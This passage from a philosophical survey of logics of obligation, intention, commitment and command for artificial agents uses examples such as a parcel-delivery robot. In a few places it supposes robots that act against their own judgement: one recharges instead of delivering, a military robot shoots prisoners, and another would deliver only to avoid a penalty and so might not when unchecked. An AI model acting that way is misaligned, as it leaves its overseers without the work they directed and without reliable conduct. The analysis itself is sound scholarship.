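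The problem comes from R13, and a designer could drop R13 and keep R14. The robot would then always intend to do what it knows it ought to do, but might fail to do it.

Enkrasia is about what the agent believes, but R14 also requires the obligation to exist. Suppose two robots in different offices both believe that they ought to water the plants on Fridays, but only one office has such a rule. R14 gives an intention only to the robot in that office, although both robots have the same beliefs. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, drop the requirement that the obligation exist in a smaller calculus. In that calculus, an agent that believes φ, and believes that it ought to bring about ψ if φ, has the goal ψ. Both robots then have the goal of watering the plants, but it doesn't follow that either will water them, because the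 smaller calculus has no counterpart to R13.

### Robots that act against their own judgement

Enkrasia is meant to rule out akrasia, or weakness of will. In *Akratic robots and the computational logic thereof* (2014), Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and colleagues argue that a robot can't have the full human form of akrasia, because it isn't conscious in the relevant sense, but that it could have a purely "intellectual" version. They imagine a military robot that knows it ought not to execute prisoners in revenge, desires to hold its fire, and shoots them anyway.

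Bringsjord and Giancola (2019), in *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*, reproduce the paper's definition, which takes its inspiration from Augustine and has eight conditions. Applied to a parcel robot that spends the morning on its charger, they are:

1. The robot believes that it ought to deliver the parcel.
2. It desires to recharge.
3. Recharging rules out delivering.
4. The robot knows this.
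5. When it recharges, its desire overrides its belief that it ought to deliver.
6. It recharges.
7. It does so because of the desire.
8. Later, it believes that it ought to have delivered the parcel instead.

Condition 8 excludes a robot that has permanently changed its mind about its duty. The paper calls condition 5 humbling because "overriding" in a robot is purely mechanical, without the surge of emotion people feel when they give in.

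None of the conditions involves intention, so akrasia in this sense isn't simply a breach of enkrasia. A robot that believes it ought to deliver and sits idle, with no competing desire, breaches enkrasia but isn't akratic. A robot that forms the intention at nine and gives in to a competing desire at ten may be akratic even though it complied with enkrasia at nine.

An akratic robot also can't exist under R13 and R14 if its obligation is real and it believes that the command is in force. The two rules imply that it delivers the parcel, while conditions 3 and 6 imply that it doesn't. The paper's description of a robot suggests where the rules might fail. A robot has a fixed substrate, comparable to an operating system, and modules that engineers can add or remove, each with its own knowledge base. If the belief about the parcel is in the substrate and a charging module controls the wheels,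 R14 could hold for the substrate without affecting what the robot does. An engineer who wants to prevent akrasia would then have to ensure that no module can move the robot without authorization from the substrate.

### Ann, Barbara and ten euros

Klein and Marra weaken enkrasia for a different reason. They follow the philosopher John Horty in replacing "the agent intends to φ" with "φ is a goal in the agent's plan". The agent has committed itself to achieving such a goal and rules out whatever it believes would prevent that. Such a goal is close to what Bratman means by an intention, though Klein and Marra avoid the word.

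In one example, you believe you ought to repay your friend Ann 10 euros. You have also promised Barbara that you will go to the movies with her, and you believe you ought to do that too, but you can't afford both.

When an agent believes it ought to do each of two things but can't do both, enkrasia turns both oughts into goals. But an agent's goals have to be consistent, both logically and with what it believes possible, because it can't be committed to two things it believes it can't do together. Broome avoids this problem by assuming that oughts never conflict. Klein and Marra find this hard to accept when the oughts come from different sources, such as a debt and a promise. They therefore allow oughts to conflict, require goals to be consistent, and limit enkrasia.

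The model is a tree of possible futures, as the agent sees them when planning. Three futures are enough here: you repay Ann and miss the movies, you go to the movies and don't repay Ann, or you stay at home and do neither. The logic has three operators, none of them for belief, because everything in the model is already relative to what the agent believes.

The model lists the agent's **basic oughts**, from which its deliberation starts, and O φ is true if φ is on the list. Your list contains "repay" and "movies". This is a simple case of neighbourhood semantics, in which a model specifies directly which propositions an operator applies to, without an accessibility relation. K and necessitation therefore fail for O, and the only rule is that if a formula is on the list, so are all logically equivalent formulas.

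**Goals (G φ)** come from the best set of basic oughts that you could fulfil together in some future. The model compares only sets to which no other basic ought could be added without making this impossible, which here are {repay} and {movies}. It also ranks the basic oughts, and the better of two sets is the one that contains the most important ought on which they differ. If debts come before outings, {repay} is the better set, so "repay" is your only goal.

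A derived ought, D φ, is true if φ holds in every admissible future, meaning every future in which you achieve all your goals. Only the first future is admissible, so D repay and D ¬movies are both true.

O movies is true because you promised to go, so you ought to go. D ¬movies is also true, because you are going to repay Ann and so ought not to go. These don't contradict each other because O and D are different operators.

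As with any fixed order, one debt outweighs any number of lesser promises. Klein and Marra also consider a stricter filter, which makes a basic ought a goal only if it belongs to *every* maximal set. "Repay" isn't in {movies} and "movies" isn't in {repay}, so you would have no goals and could blamelessly stay home all day. That seems wrong when two people are counting on you, and Klein and Marra choose the more tolerant filter.

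### What remains of enkrasia

Three axioms connect the operators.

- G φ → O φ: every goal comes from a basic ought.
- G φ → D φ: every goal is also a derived ought.
- O φ ∧ ¬G φ → D ¬φ: if a basic ought isn't a goal, the agent's goals rule it out.

The third axiom, which Klein and Marra call Max, is equivalent to ¬D ¬φ → (O φ → G φ). This is a qualified form of enkrasia, in which a basic ought becomes a goal unless the agent's other goals or its beliefs about what is possible rule it out.

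Derived oughts obey K and necessitation, and they can't include a contradiction, so goals don't conflict. If G φ and G ¬φ were both true, D φ and D ¬φ would be too, and by K the agent would have a derived ought to do something contradictory.

Klein and Marra also use the two kinds of ought to decide which inferences from one ought to another are sound. Your reasoning about the movies uses the axiom □φ → D φ, where □ means "in every future the agent considers possible".

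1. G repay, because the filter selects it.
2. □(repay → ¬movies), since you can't afford both.
3. D repay, from 1.
4. D(repay → ¬movies), from 2.
5. D ¬movies, from 3 and 4 by K.

The conclusion is always a derived ought, never a new basic ought or goal. If your goal is to mail a letter, you get a derived ought to mail it or burn it, and also a derived ought not to burn it. The ought to mail it or burn it can't become a goal, which blocks Ross's inference for goals.

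It also helps with the case of the dental patient. If she believes that she ought to have the filling, then the filling is her goal and the pain is only a derived ought. But anything she has to do to get the filling, such as travelling to the dentist, is also only a derived ought. A necessary means and an unavoidable side effect both hold in all admissible futures, so D can't distinguish them as Bratman's theory does.

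Max covers the case where the manager wants the parcel robot to take the parcel upstairs and the security office wants the parcel kept downstairs. Both demands are basic oughts, but only one becomes a goal. The robot still believes that it ought to meet the other demand, so it can follow Dignum and colleagues' norm by telling whoever made it that it won't be met.

But Max is still an axiom, so the logic rules out an agent who ignores a basic ought for no reason. Klein and Marra open their paper with someone who believes that she ought to repay Ann, makes no plan to do so and books a day of aromatherapy at a spa. Their logic describes how she ought to plan but can't describe what she does.

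### What the completeness theorems establish

Klein and Marra prove that the logic without □ is sound and complete, meaning that its axioms and rules imply exactly the formulas that are true in all the models. To prove completeness, they take any consistent set of formulas and build a model for it in which every goal is true in all futures and every other basic ought is false in all of them. Max guarantees that this is possible, because it implies D ¬φ for every basic ought φ that isn't a goal. Every future in this model is admissible, which isn't a problem as long as the language can't refer to futures that the agent considers possible but has ruled out.

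The operator □ lets us define ◇φ, "φ is possible", as ¬□¬φ. The extended logic then yields G φ → ◇φ, so an agent never has a goal that it believes impossible. But its completeness is weaker, because it holds only for finite sets of formulas, and some infinite sets are consistent but have no model.

Suppose an agent could go to the movies, has a derived ought not to go, and has no basic oughts. Stating that it has no basic oughts takes infinitely many formulas, ¬O ψ for every ψ. Any finite selection of these formulas has a model, in which some basic ought that the selection doesn't mention rules out the movies. The full set has no model, because an agent without basic oughts has no goals, so all its futures are admissible, including the one in which it goes. This situation never arises for a robot with a finite list of rules.

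### When the options change

New information can change goals and derived oughts while the basic oughts stay the same. Klein and Marra extend the example over one day. At first you believe you can reach Ann's house only by car or bus.

| What you learn | Goals | Derived oughts |
|---|---|---|
| (at the start) | repay Ann | go by car or bus; skip the movies |
| The car battery is dead | repay Ann | go by bus; skip the movies |
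| Ann lives within walking distance | repay Ann | go by bus or on foot; skip the movies |
| You have more money at home | repay Ann, see the movie with Barbara | go by bus or on foot; go to the movies |

The goal of repaying Ann stays the same through all three changes, while the derived oughts are different each time. This fits Bratman's view that intentions resist reconsideration. Formally, each piece of information is a small model that a product operation combines with the tree. The operation can't simply delete futures, so the news about the battery turns the future in which you drive into a second future in which you take the bus.

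Goals aren't always this stable. Suppose you have also promised to feed a neighbour's cat this evening, and this promise ranks below going to the movies. While you can't afford the movies, your goals are to repay Ann and feed the cat. Then you find the extra money, but the film is on when the cat needs feeding. Your goals are now to repay Ann and see the film, so gaining an option has removed the goal of feeding the cat. Klein and Marra prove that new options never remove a goal if every basic ought that ranks above a goal is itself a goal. That condition wasn't met here, since going to the movies ranked above feeding the cat and wasn't yet a goal. They also prove that losing options can give an agent new goals only if it also removes others.

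The instability arises because the agent works out its goals afresh each time. It could instead change them as little as possible, but then a false alarm can change its goals permanently. Suppose you could do any two of three errands but not all three, and you have chosen the first and second. You hear that this pair is impossible and switch to the first and third. Then you hear that the report was wrong. With minimal change you stick with the first and third, although your options are the same as at the start. This stability suits an agent for which replanning takes a lot of effort, but the manager may find the agent hard to predict.

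### The two answers compared

R14 gives a different result for Ann and Barbara. Suppose you actually have both obligations, to repay Ann given the loan and to go to the movies given the promise, and you believe that you have them and that both conditions hold. R14 then applies to each obligation, so you know that you intend to repay Ann and that you intend to go to the movies. The calculus doesn't require intentions to be consistent, so the contradiction appears only with R13, by which you do both although you can't afford to.

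| | Repaying Ann | The movies | The conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| R14 alone | intention | intention | unresolved |
| R14 and R13 | happens | happens | contradiction |
| The rule of Govindarajulu and colleagues | goal | goal | unresolved |
| Klein and Marra | goal | basic ought, but no goal | settled by ranking |

A designer who prefers R14 can avoid the conflict by adding a condition, so that the promise binds you only if you have enough money left after paying your debts. R14 then gives only the intention to repay Ann. This works for two oughts, but with many the designer has to foresee every conflict. It also removes the obligation to Barbara, and with it the reason to call her.

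The 2018 paper on tentacular AI describes a similar case. A household agent detects carbon monoxide at night and can wake the family only by breaking contracts that forbid it to disturb them. The paper uses separate operators for legal and moral obligations and has the moral obligation override the legal one, but it gives no rule for this. Some filter like Klein and Marra's would have to be applied before R14.

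### Is enkrasia a requirement of its own?

Wooram Lee argues that enkratic rationality is a form of instrumental rationality, which requires agents to take the necessary means to their ends. In a simple version of this idea, every rational agent has the standing aim of doing what it ought to do. In that case, a robot that believes it ought to deliver the parcel but doesn't intend to fails to take a means to its end, so no separate enkratic principle is needed.

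Klein and Marra's axioms suggest a reply, because they keep the two requirements separate. G φ → D φ and K lead from goals to what they require, which is the instrumental part, while Max leads from oughts to goals. Max doesn't follow from the other axioms. If the woman at the spa has no goals, every future is admissible and all the other axioms hold, but Max fails because she ought to repay Ann, could do so, and hasn't made it a goal. To derive Max, one has to add the standing aim, which has to be something like fulfilling as many oughts as possible in order of importance, and that is nearly Max itself. The aim of doing *everything* one ought to do wouldn't work, because it is impossible to achieve in the case of Ann and Barbara, and a rational agent would drop it.

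Someone who agrees with Lee can answer that an agent without any such aim doesn't sincerely believe it ought to do anything. This answer is close to Gibbard's view and has the same difficulty with people who seem to believe they ought to repay their friends but don't care.

Andrew Reisner goes further and doubts that enkrasia, in its classic form, is a requirement of rationality. He suggests it may belong to a wider class of requirements on agents. One reason for such doubts is that the familiar requirements of rationality depend only on the form of an agent's attitudes. For example, it is irrational to believe both φ and ¬φ, whatever φ is about. Enkrasia also depends on what the belief is about. A robot that believes the office rules *require* a delivery but doesn't intend to make one may be disobedient, but it isn't incoherent. It could be called irrational only if it believed that it *ought*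 to deliver, all things considered.

The usual defence is that this belief is special because it answers the same question as the intention. An agent that asks what to do, concludes that it ought to deliver, and then settles on recharging has given two incompatible answers. This defence seems right for beliefs about what one ought to do all things considered, but much less so for the entries in a robot's list of office rules. A designer who applies R14 or Max to such entries treats each one as a verdict about what to do, though Max at least allows other entries to outweigh it.

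## Can an agent's own goals and intentions create obligations?

Suppose the parcel robot plans to open the parcel and keep what is inside. Let x stand for "the robot keeps the contents". A bridge from intention to obligation would read

I φ → O φ

With axiom D for obligation, it leads to an odd result:

1. I x, by assumption.
2. O x, from 1 by the bridge.
3. ¬O ¬x, from 2 by D.

The robot ought to keep the contents, and nothing forbids it. The same proof works for any plan, so no agent could intend something forbidden, and agents could do wrong only by accident.

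In possible-worlds terms, the axiom holds exactly when every ideal world is an intention world. In the four-world model of the parcel, w2 is ideal, but the robot means to use the lift, so w2 isn't an intention world. To restore the axiom, we would have to stop counting w2 as ideal, and then it would be obligatory that the lift works.

Restricting the axiom to permitted plans doesn't help much. Suppose the robot intends to recharge at ten, which is permitted. Under the restricted axiom, it now ought to do so. If this obligation lapses as soon as the robot changes its mind, it never constrained the robot. If the obligation outlasts the intention, a robot that decides to count envelopes instead has done something wrong. Bratman calls the underlying mistake bootstrapping. If forming an intention were enough to give an agent a new reason to carry it out, people could make a foolish plan reasonable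 just by adopting it.

### A decision and then a commitment

Dignum, Meyer and colleagues (1996), in *A Modal Approach to Intentions, Commitments and Obligations*, separate two acts that the axiom runs together. A decision leads to an intention. It changes how the agent stands to possible future worlds but doesn't change what is obligatory. A commitment to perform the intended action does change that, and the action becomes obligatory, though the agent may never perform it. In the notation of dynamic logic, where [a]φ means that φ holds after action a, we can write the two steps as

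- [decide a] I a
- I a → [commit a] O a

A robot that decides to keep the contents of a parcel therefore has a wrongful intention and no obligation to act on it.

In these formulas, O is the dynamic operator, which applies to an action and expresses what an agent ought to do. The logic also has a static operator for what ought to be the case. This static operator resembles the O of standard deontic logic, but it depends on the history of the world as well as its present state.

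To see why the history matters, suppose the lift works but jolts, and the parcel is fragile. At nine the robot decides to take the ramp and commits to it. At ten it takes the lift instead, and the parcel arrives undamaged. The robot and parcel are now where the ramp would have left them, so an operator that depends only on the present state would not show that anything went wrong.

| What the robot does | Intention | Obligation |
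|---|---|---|
| decides on the ramp | to take the ramp | none |
| commits itself to the ramp | to take the ramp | it ought to take the ramp |
| takes the lift | none | it ought to be that it has just taken the ramp |

In the last row the obligation is static and concerns the past. The robot ought to have just taken the ramp, but it didn't. Together these two facts represent the broken commitment. Dignum and colleagues include the history so that they can compare how an agent reached a state with how it had committed itself to reach it. The robot can't go back and take the ramp, so any obligation it has now, such as telling the manager, must come from a further rule.

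The two formulas above deal with wrongful plans but not with wrongful promises. If the robot decides to keep the contents and then promises an accomplice to do so, it acquires an obligation to keep them. The formulas also make the obligation depend on the intention, so a robot that promises to take the ramp while intending to take the lift acquires no obligation under these formulas, even though the manager relied on its word.

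### Owing it to somebody

*Agent-oriented programming* (Shoham, 1993) adds a second agent to the obligation operator, the one to whom the obligation is owed. OBL(a, b, φ) means that agent a has an obligation to agent b that φ. The notation here omits the times that Shoham attaches to every formula. He treats a decision as an obligation to oneself, OBL(a, a, φ).

Suppose that at nine the robot decides, without telling anyone, to sort the mail room, and also promises an accountant that it will bring her parcel up by eleven. At ten it would rather recharge. On Shoham's account, an obligation lasts until the other party releases the agent or the agent realizes it can't fulfil the obligation. The robot can release itself from its decision about the mail room because it is itself the other party, but only the accountant can release it from the promise.

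It is doubtful that something one can cancel at will is an obligation. The philosopher Marcus Singer argued in 1959 that there are no duties to oneself for this reason. Shoham can reply that he needs only a data structure for actions that are due, and that in his system a decision stands until the agent explicitly cancels it.

He also assumes good faith. An agent with an obligation that φ must believe both that it can bring φ about and that φ will happen. This excludes lying promises by definition, since a robot that doesn't intend to bring the parcel has no obligation to bring it. It also means that an agent can't have an obligation it expects to breach, so the robot's obligation to the accountant ends once it sees that it will be late.

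Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, starts from social commitments and holds that they can't be reduced to anything internal to the debtor. A social commitment C(x, y, G, p) relates a debtor x, a creditor y, a group G whose rules apply, and a condition p that discharges it. Whether the debtor has met the commitment depends on the world and not on anyone's state of mind, unless p itself mentions one. For example, a commitment that the parcel be on her desk differs from a commitment that she believe it is there. Even an insincere promise creates a commitment.

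| | Sorting the mail room | Bringing the accountant's parcel |
|---|---|---|
| Intention plus commitment | an intention, no obligation | an obligation, if the robot intended it |
| Shoham's obligations | owed to itself, and it can cancel | owed to her, and she can release it |
| Singh's social commitments | none | owed to her, under the office's rules |

The office's rules determine how the commitment can change after the promise. The accountant can release the robot, or assign her claim to a colleague who will be at the desk at eleven. Another robot can take over the delivery. Singh also lets the debtor, here the robot, cancel if the group's policies allow it, so an office might let the robot back out with an hour's warning. He considers the terms for revoking a commitment as important as the terms for satisfying it.

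A scenario in Shoham's paper shows why the group is useful. Calvin, a welding robot, promises Alfred that it will weld ten car bodies that day. With six still to do, Brenda asks for four urgent ones. Calvin refuses because of its promise, and Alfred won't release it. Brenda then appeals to Dashiel, the program that coordinates the plant, which orders Calvin to weld two of her cars and then as many of Alfred's as time allows. Neither of Shoham's grounds for ending an obligation applies, since Alfred hasn't agreed and Calvin could still have kept its promise. In Singh's scheme, the group can also release a debtor, so Dashiel can release Calvin on behalf of the plant.

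Singh defines "ought" as a commitment that the debtor owes to the group itself and can't cancel. This covers office rules and laws. But a gang is also a group, and the robot's promise to its accomplice is a valid commitment under the gang's rules. The definition ties every ought to a group but doesn't specify which groups have any authority.

Nine years later, Singh's *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments* gave these debts a formal semantics. C(r, u) now means that the debtor is committed to the creditor to bring about u if r holds. If the robot has promised to bring the parcel once the accountant has signed for it, the commitment becomes unconditional when she signs. It is no longer active once the parcel arrives. As with the labelled obligations of Dignum, Morley and colleagues, only debts to the same person must be consistent.

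The models list the propositions an agent is committed to, much like Klein and Marra's basic oughts, so K and necessitation don't hold automatically. But Ross's paradox returns through one of the principles Singh favours, C(r, u ∧ v) ∧ ¬u → C(r, u), under which someone who owes two things together owes each one that isn't yet done. Let m again be "the robot mails the letter" and b "it burns the letter", and suppose it has done neither.

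1. C(true, m), by assumption.
2. C(true, (m ∨ b) ∧ m), from 1, because the two conditions are equivalent.
3. C(true, m ∨ b), from 2 by the principle, because m ∨ b is false.

As with Ross's original version, this matters only to a system that gives credit for each commitment discharged.

Bergstra and Burgess (2008), in *A static Theory of Promises*, question whether promises should be understood through obligations. They find promises simpler than obligations, and better at reducing uncertainty about what agents will do. If a robot promises to come, an accountant can plan her morning around that promise, and if the robot doesn't come, she trusts its next promise less. The idea of a promise also applies to things without a mind, such as a resistor that a catalogue lists at 500 ohms to within 5%. Bergstra and Burgess also report Patrick Atiyah's point that a promise may merely acknowledge an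 existing obligation, as with a banknote's promise to pay the bearer.

Trust may well be enough to predict what people will do after a broken promise, but it doesn't explain what the accountant is entitled to. The robot owed her the parcel even if she never trusted it and so lost no trust when it failed to come.

### Actions that start and end an obligation

A designer who wants a program to track an agent's obligations has to specify which actions create them. Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap (2026) do this in *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus* for actions that oblige the agent performing them. In their example, an agent that unlocks a door must get it locked again, and locking it creates a duty to notify the manager. The obligation doesn't depend on the agent's intentions, so an agent that unlocks the wrong door by mistake must still get it locked again.

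A situation in this calculus is a sequence of actions. Each situation has a set of deontic alternatives, which serve as its ideal worlds. An axiom determines how the alternatives change with each action:

- If the agent walks to the door, it does so in every alternative too, and its obligations carry over.
- If it unlocks the door, the new alternatives are all situations in which the door is locked.
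- If it notifies the manager, the new alternatives are all situations in which the manager has *not* heard.

The rule for notifying the manager ends the duty to notify, as intended, but it also creates the opposite duty. If, in every alternative, the manager has not heard, then by the definition of obligation it is now obligatory that the manager not hear. A single alternative in which the manager hasn't heard would be enough to end the original duty without creating its opposite.

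A theorem summarizes the intended behaviour by stating that an obligation, once created by an action, lasts until an action fulfils it. This is stricter than the informal idea that an obligation lasts until something stops it. If a manager withdraws a command to take a parcel upstairs, the theorem implies that the robot still ought to deliver it, because withdrawing the command doesn't move the parcel. A designer can avoid this by making the obligation disjunctive from the start, so that it is fulfilled if the parcel is upstairs or the manager has withdrawn the command.

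Kalala and colleagues extend regression, a method that works backwards, to find out what is obligatory after a series of actions. For example, if an agent unlocks a door at time 10 and presses its opening button at time 20, they use it to work out whether the door ought then to be locked.

1. Pressing the button neither creates nor ends an obligation here, so the question becomes whether the door ought to be locked just after time 10.
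2. Unlocking does create an obligation, so the question becomes whether some action available at the start would leave the door locked in every alternative.
3. Locking it would. The answer is yes.

The regression theorem guarantees that a sentence follows from the whole theory exactly when its rewritten form follows from the description of the initial situation, together with some axioms about names and about the initial alternatives. A program can therefore take a finite log of actions and work out what was obligatory at the end of it. The log has to be given because the method excludes sentences that quantify over situations, such as "the agent will at some point be free of this duty". Kalala and colleagues leave breaches, and the duties that follow from them, to future work, so for now a robot that never locks the door remains obliged to lock it.

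### In order to evade arrest

Goals seem to give rise to oughts in another way. The philosopher Stephen Finlay contrasts two sentences. "If Max is trying to evade arrest, he ought to mingle with the crowd" sounds wrong because it implies that his aim gives him a duty. "In order to evade arrest, Max ought to mingle with the crowd" sounds fine because it means only that mingling would work best.

Yan and He (2025), in *A logic for instrumental obligation*, give a semantics for sentences of the second form. "In order that X, it ought to be that Y" is true if

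- X is not yet true,
- making Y true would make X true, and
- no other way of making X true has a better outcome.

They use a causal model to work out what would happen. The model has an equation for each variable that depends on others. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and recalculates the variables that depend on it. A priority list determines which outcomes are better. In their example, John wants to lose weight and can exercise or take pills. Either works, but the pills have side effects, and avoiding those is the top priority, so he ought to exercise in order to lose weight.

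Yan and He prove that their axioms are sound and complete for these models, and that deciding whether a formula is satisfiable is NP-complete. Satisfiability in ordinary propositional logic is also NP-complete, so adding causes and priorities does not move the problem into a harder complexity class.

However, their definition needs a restriction. It compares Y with every intervention that achieves the goal, including one that sets the goal itself to true. Suppose exercise has no effect on John, so that pills are the only way for him to lose weight. Setting "John loses weight" to true has no side effects, so under the definition it is better than taking the pills, and it is not the case that he ought to take them. Counting only interventions on things that John can do would solve this.

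In this logic, having a goal doesn't create a duty. "In order to steal the parcel, the robot ought to distract the clerk" may be true, and the robot may have that goal, but it doesn't follow that the robot ought to distract the clerk. This avoids the problem with I φ → O φ. An instrumental obligation also doesn't imply that the goal is good. The priority list could rank theft last and the sentence about the clerk would still be true, because it compares only ways of stealing the parcel.

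### Obligation as the best way to satisfy one's goals

Kowalski and Satoh (2017), in *Obligation as Optimal Goal Satisfaction*, do define obligation in terms of goals. They use abductive logic programming, in which an agent has a set of beliefs, a set of goals, and a list of assumptions that it may add, including its own possible actions. Its task is to add assumptions until all its goals are true. An obligation that the agent can breach becomes a goal with a worse alternative. With s for "the robot receives a sanction", the noon deadline becomes

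d ∨ s

A separate ordering ranks the models that satisfy the goals, and O φ holds when φ is true in all the best ones. The robot can satisfy its goal by delivering, taking the sanction, or both. If models without a sanction are better, the robot delivers and takes no sanction in all the best models, so O d holds.

This distinguishes what an obligation implies from what would satisfy it. The obligation to mail a letter still implies O(m ∨ b), the obligation to mail it or burn it, but no best model contains burning it, so burning it doesn't satisfy the obligation. Kowalski and Satoh conclude that Ross's paradox is a confusion between the two. The approach also handles conflicts sensibly. If the manager wants the parcel upstairs, the security office wants it downstairs, and the robot will be sanctioned for disappointing either, there are two best models. The robot ought to satisfy one or the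 other, and it is free to choose which.

Promises are handled by a general goal that whatever an agent promises to do happens. If an agent promises to bring the accountant's parcel, bringing it becomes a particular goal, which a designer can soften by adding a sanction. As in the 1996 logic, the obligation requires an act of promising, but here the general goal of keeping promises replaces the intention.

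The definition gives an odd result after a breach. Once noon has passed, d is no longer possible, and the best remaining model is the one with the sanction. Since ¬d is true there, O ¬d follows, so the parcel ought not to arrive on time. Kowalski and Satoh accept a similar result in which Smith, once robbed, ought to have been robbed. They admit this is unintuitive but reply that nobody has to *make* true what is already true. That is a fair answer for an agent deciding what to do next. But a manager who wants to know what the robot failed to do has to infer it from the sanction, whereas the history in the 1996 logic contains it directly.

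A deeper difficulty is that Kowalski and Satoh treat an agent's personal goals, the goals of a society and the orders of an authority in the same way. If one of the robot's goals is to keep the contents of the parcel, and that goal has no alternative, then the robot keeps them in every model that satisfies the goals, and O x follows. An agent's own goals, at least, can therefore create obligations in this logic.

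Where there is an alternative, the result depends on the ordering. One of their examples is a library rule under which a reader returns a book on time or becomes liable to a fine, and they say the preferable option depends on the agent and the circumstances. Suppose a rich reader would rather pay the fine than give up the book. In her best model she keeps the book and pays, so by the definition she ought to keep it. By the library's standards, she ought to return it, and the fine is a penalty rather than a price. To get the library's answer, the designer must replace her ordering with the library's, and her goals give no reason to do that.

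## How can a logic represent obedience to a command?

A robot obeys its manager when it does what the manager commanded because the manager commanded it. For this to happen, the command must create an obligation, and the robot must adopt that obligation and act because of it. Logics of commands have mostly dealt with how a command creates an obligation.

### What a command changes

*Acts of Commanding and Changing Obligations* (Yamada, 2007) describes an office where the temperature has risen above 30 degrees. You can open the window, turn on the air conditioner or put up with the heat. Then your boss commands you to open the window. The window is still shut and you can still do any of the three things, but now only opening the window meets your obligations.

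Yamada's logic has an obligation operator for each agent. We can picture its accessibility relation as arrows from each world to the worlds compatible with that agent's obligations. Before the command, your arrows lead to worlds of all three kinds, so each option is permitted and none is obligatory. The command deletes every arrow of yours that leads to a world where the window stays shut. It doesn't change your colleagues' arrows or the separate set of arrows that represents what is possible. In the system of Kalala et al., by contrast, an action creates obligations for whoever performs it.

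Let "open" stand for "the window is open at the required time", and let [!open]φ mean that φ holds after somebody commands you to see to it that the window is open. The central axiom is

[!φ]O ψ ↔ O(φ → [!φ]ψ)

Commanding φ makes ψ obligatory exactly when ψ holds after the command in every previously acceptable world where φ is true. This lets us prove that a boss's command creates an obligation.

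1. [!open]open ↔ open, because a command doesn't move the window.
2. O(open → open), by necessitation.
3. O(open → [!open]open), from 1 and 2.
4. [!open]O open, from 3 by the axiom.

Commands usually generate obligations, a principle written [!φ]O φ. Yamada restricts it to sentences φ that don't mention the agent's own obligations or permissions. Suppose a manager commands a robot to get itself permitted to enter the server room. The robot has one arrow from world s to world t and another from t to u, and it enters the server room only in u. Entering is permitted at t because of the arrow from t to u. It isn't permitted at u, which has no arrows leaving it, so the command deletes the arrow from t to u, and with it the permission at t. The arrow from s to t survives, so after the command it isn't obligatory at s that entering be permitted, even though the manager commanded it.

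The obligation a command creates doesn't depend on your reaction. As Yamada points out, refusing your boss's command to open the window couldn't count as disobedience if the refusal made the command void. The command also takes effect even if you form no intention to open the window. *Logical dynamics of some speech acts that affect obligations and preferences* (Yamada, 2008) therefore uses one kind of update for commands, which change obligations, and another for acts that change the listener's preferences.

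The logic assumes that whoever gives the command has the authority to give it. *Promises, Impositions, and other Directionals* (2014) starts without this assumption. It calls a command an "imposition" and holds that the resulting obligation is often empty. This seems right when a passer-by tells the parcel robot to fetch him a sandwich. The two views are compatible if Yamada's principle applies only to commands from people with authority, such as the manager.

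Commands only delete arrows, so a later command cannot undo an earlier one. When Ken Satoh asked whether authorities could change their minds, Yamada suggested using the record of past commands. If the manager withdraws the order about the parcel, we go back to the model as it was before that order and apply only the orders that came after it.

### São Paulo or Tokyo

Suppose your boss commands you to attend a logic conference in São Paulo, and your political guru commands you to join a demonstration in Tokyo on the same day. No flight is fast enough for both. Yamada, in *Logical Dynamics of Commands and Obligations*, gives each obligation operator a second label for the authority who issued the command. With Oᵇ for what you owe your boss and Oᵍ for what you owe your guru, your situation is

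Oᵇ São Paulo ∧ Oᵍ Tokyo ∧ ¬(São Paulo ∧ Tokyo)

This is consistent because each command deletes arrows from a different set. You can obey either command, but obeying one means disobeying the other.

The last part of the formula means only that you will not in fact do both. Yamada considers writing instead that doing both is impossible, but the logic's possibility operator covers anything that could have been the case. Since there could have been faster aircraft, doing both would count as possible even if no existing aircraft is fast enough.

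The result is different if a single boss commands you to attend the conference and then commands you not to. Together, the two commands delete every arrow in the boss's set. No acceptable worlds are left, so everything is obligatory with respect to the boss, including both staying at home and not staying at home. Yamada calls this a dead end, and because of it the logic can't include axiom D. The labelled obligations of Dignum, Morley and colleagues rule this case out. Yamada's version is more realistic, since bosses do sometimes contradict themselves, but a robot that reasoned with it would learn nothing useful from the contradictory commands and would do better to ask which one the boss meant.

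### Doing it because of the command

Yamada's logic can't express the reason for an action. His example is a soldier who may fire only at his captain's command. "The captain has commanded it and the soldier fires" is also true if the soldier didn't hear the command and fired in a panic.

The philosopher Charles Hamblin wanted to exclude such cases with his notion of wholehearted satisfaction, which *A Logic of Delegation* (Norman and Reed, 2009) uses. To satisfy a command wholeheartedly, an agent must always have a partial strategy for satisfying it, from the moment someone issues it, and must always do something that the strategy allows. The strategy can leave details open, so the parcel robot may start with "by lift or ramp" and settle on one later. If the robot sits on its charger while a clerk carries the parcel up, the manager gets what he commanded, but the robot hasn't wholeheartedly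 satisfied the command.

However, a robot that makes a delivery only to clear a full shelf can have the same strategy and take the same steps as an obedient one. Wholehearted satisfaction rules out accidental compliance but not compliance from other motives, so a definition of obedience must also require adoption.

The following definition is an illustration that combines these ideas and doesn't come from any of these authors. As before, c is "the manager's command is in force" and r is "the robot delivers the parcel itself by noon". Let Oᵐ r mean that r is obligatory with respect to the manager, and let f be "the robot has brought the parcel up itself and it is not past noon". The robot obeys if it meets these conditions:

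- **Command:** c ∧ Oᵐ r. The command is in force, and the robot ought to deliver because of it.
- **Adoption:** B c ∧ B Oᵐ r ∧ PG(f, Oᵐ r). The robot believes both of these things and has a persistent goal of delivering, relative to the obligation. If it came to believe that the manager had withdrawn the command, it would give up the goal.
- **Indifference to penalties:** the robot would keep the goal if it came to believe that nobody would penalize a failure and its other beliefs stayed the same.
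- **Action:** r is true, and the robot brought it about by carrying out a plan for this goal.

The adoption condition is nearly the same as the one in the discussion of adopted obligations. It isn't enough by itself. When the manager withdraws the command, the penalty goes too, so a robot that delivers only to avoid the penalty also stops. To distinguish obedience from avoiding a penalty, we have to vary the command and the penalty separately.

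| Why the robot delivers | It hears that the command is withdrawn | It hears that nobody will penalize a failure |
|---|---|---|
| To clear a full shelf | still delivers | still delivers |
| To avoid a penalty | stops | stops |
| Because of the command | stops | still delivers |

In everyday speech, we might say that the robot avoiding a penalty also obeys, if only out of fear. A manager who just wants the parcel upstairs may not care why the robot takes it there, but the reason matters when nobody is checking, because a robot that acts only to avoid a penalty may then not deliver the parcel.

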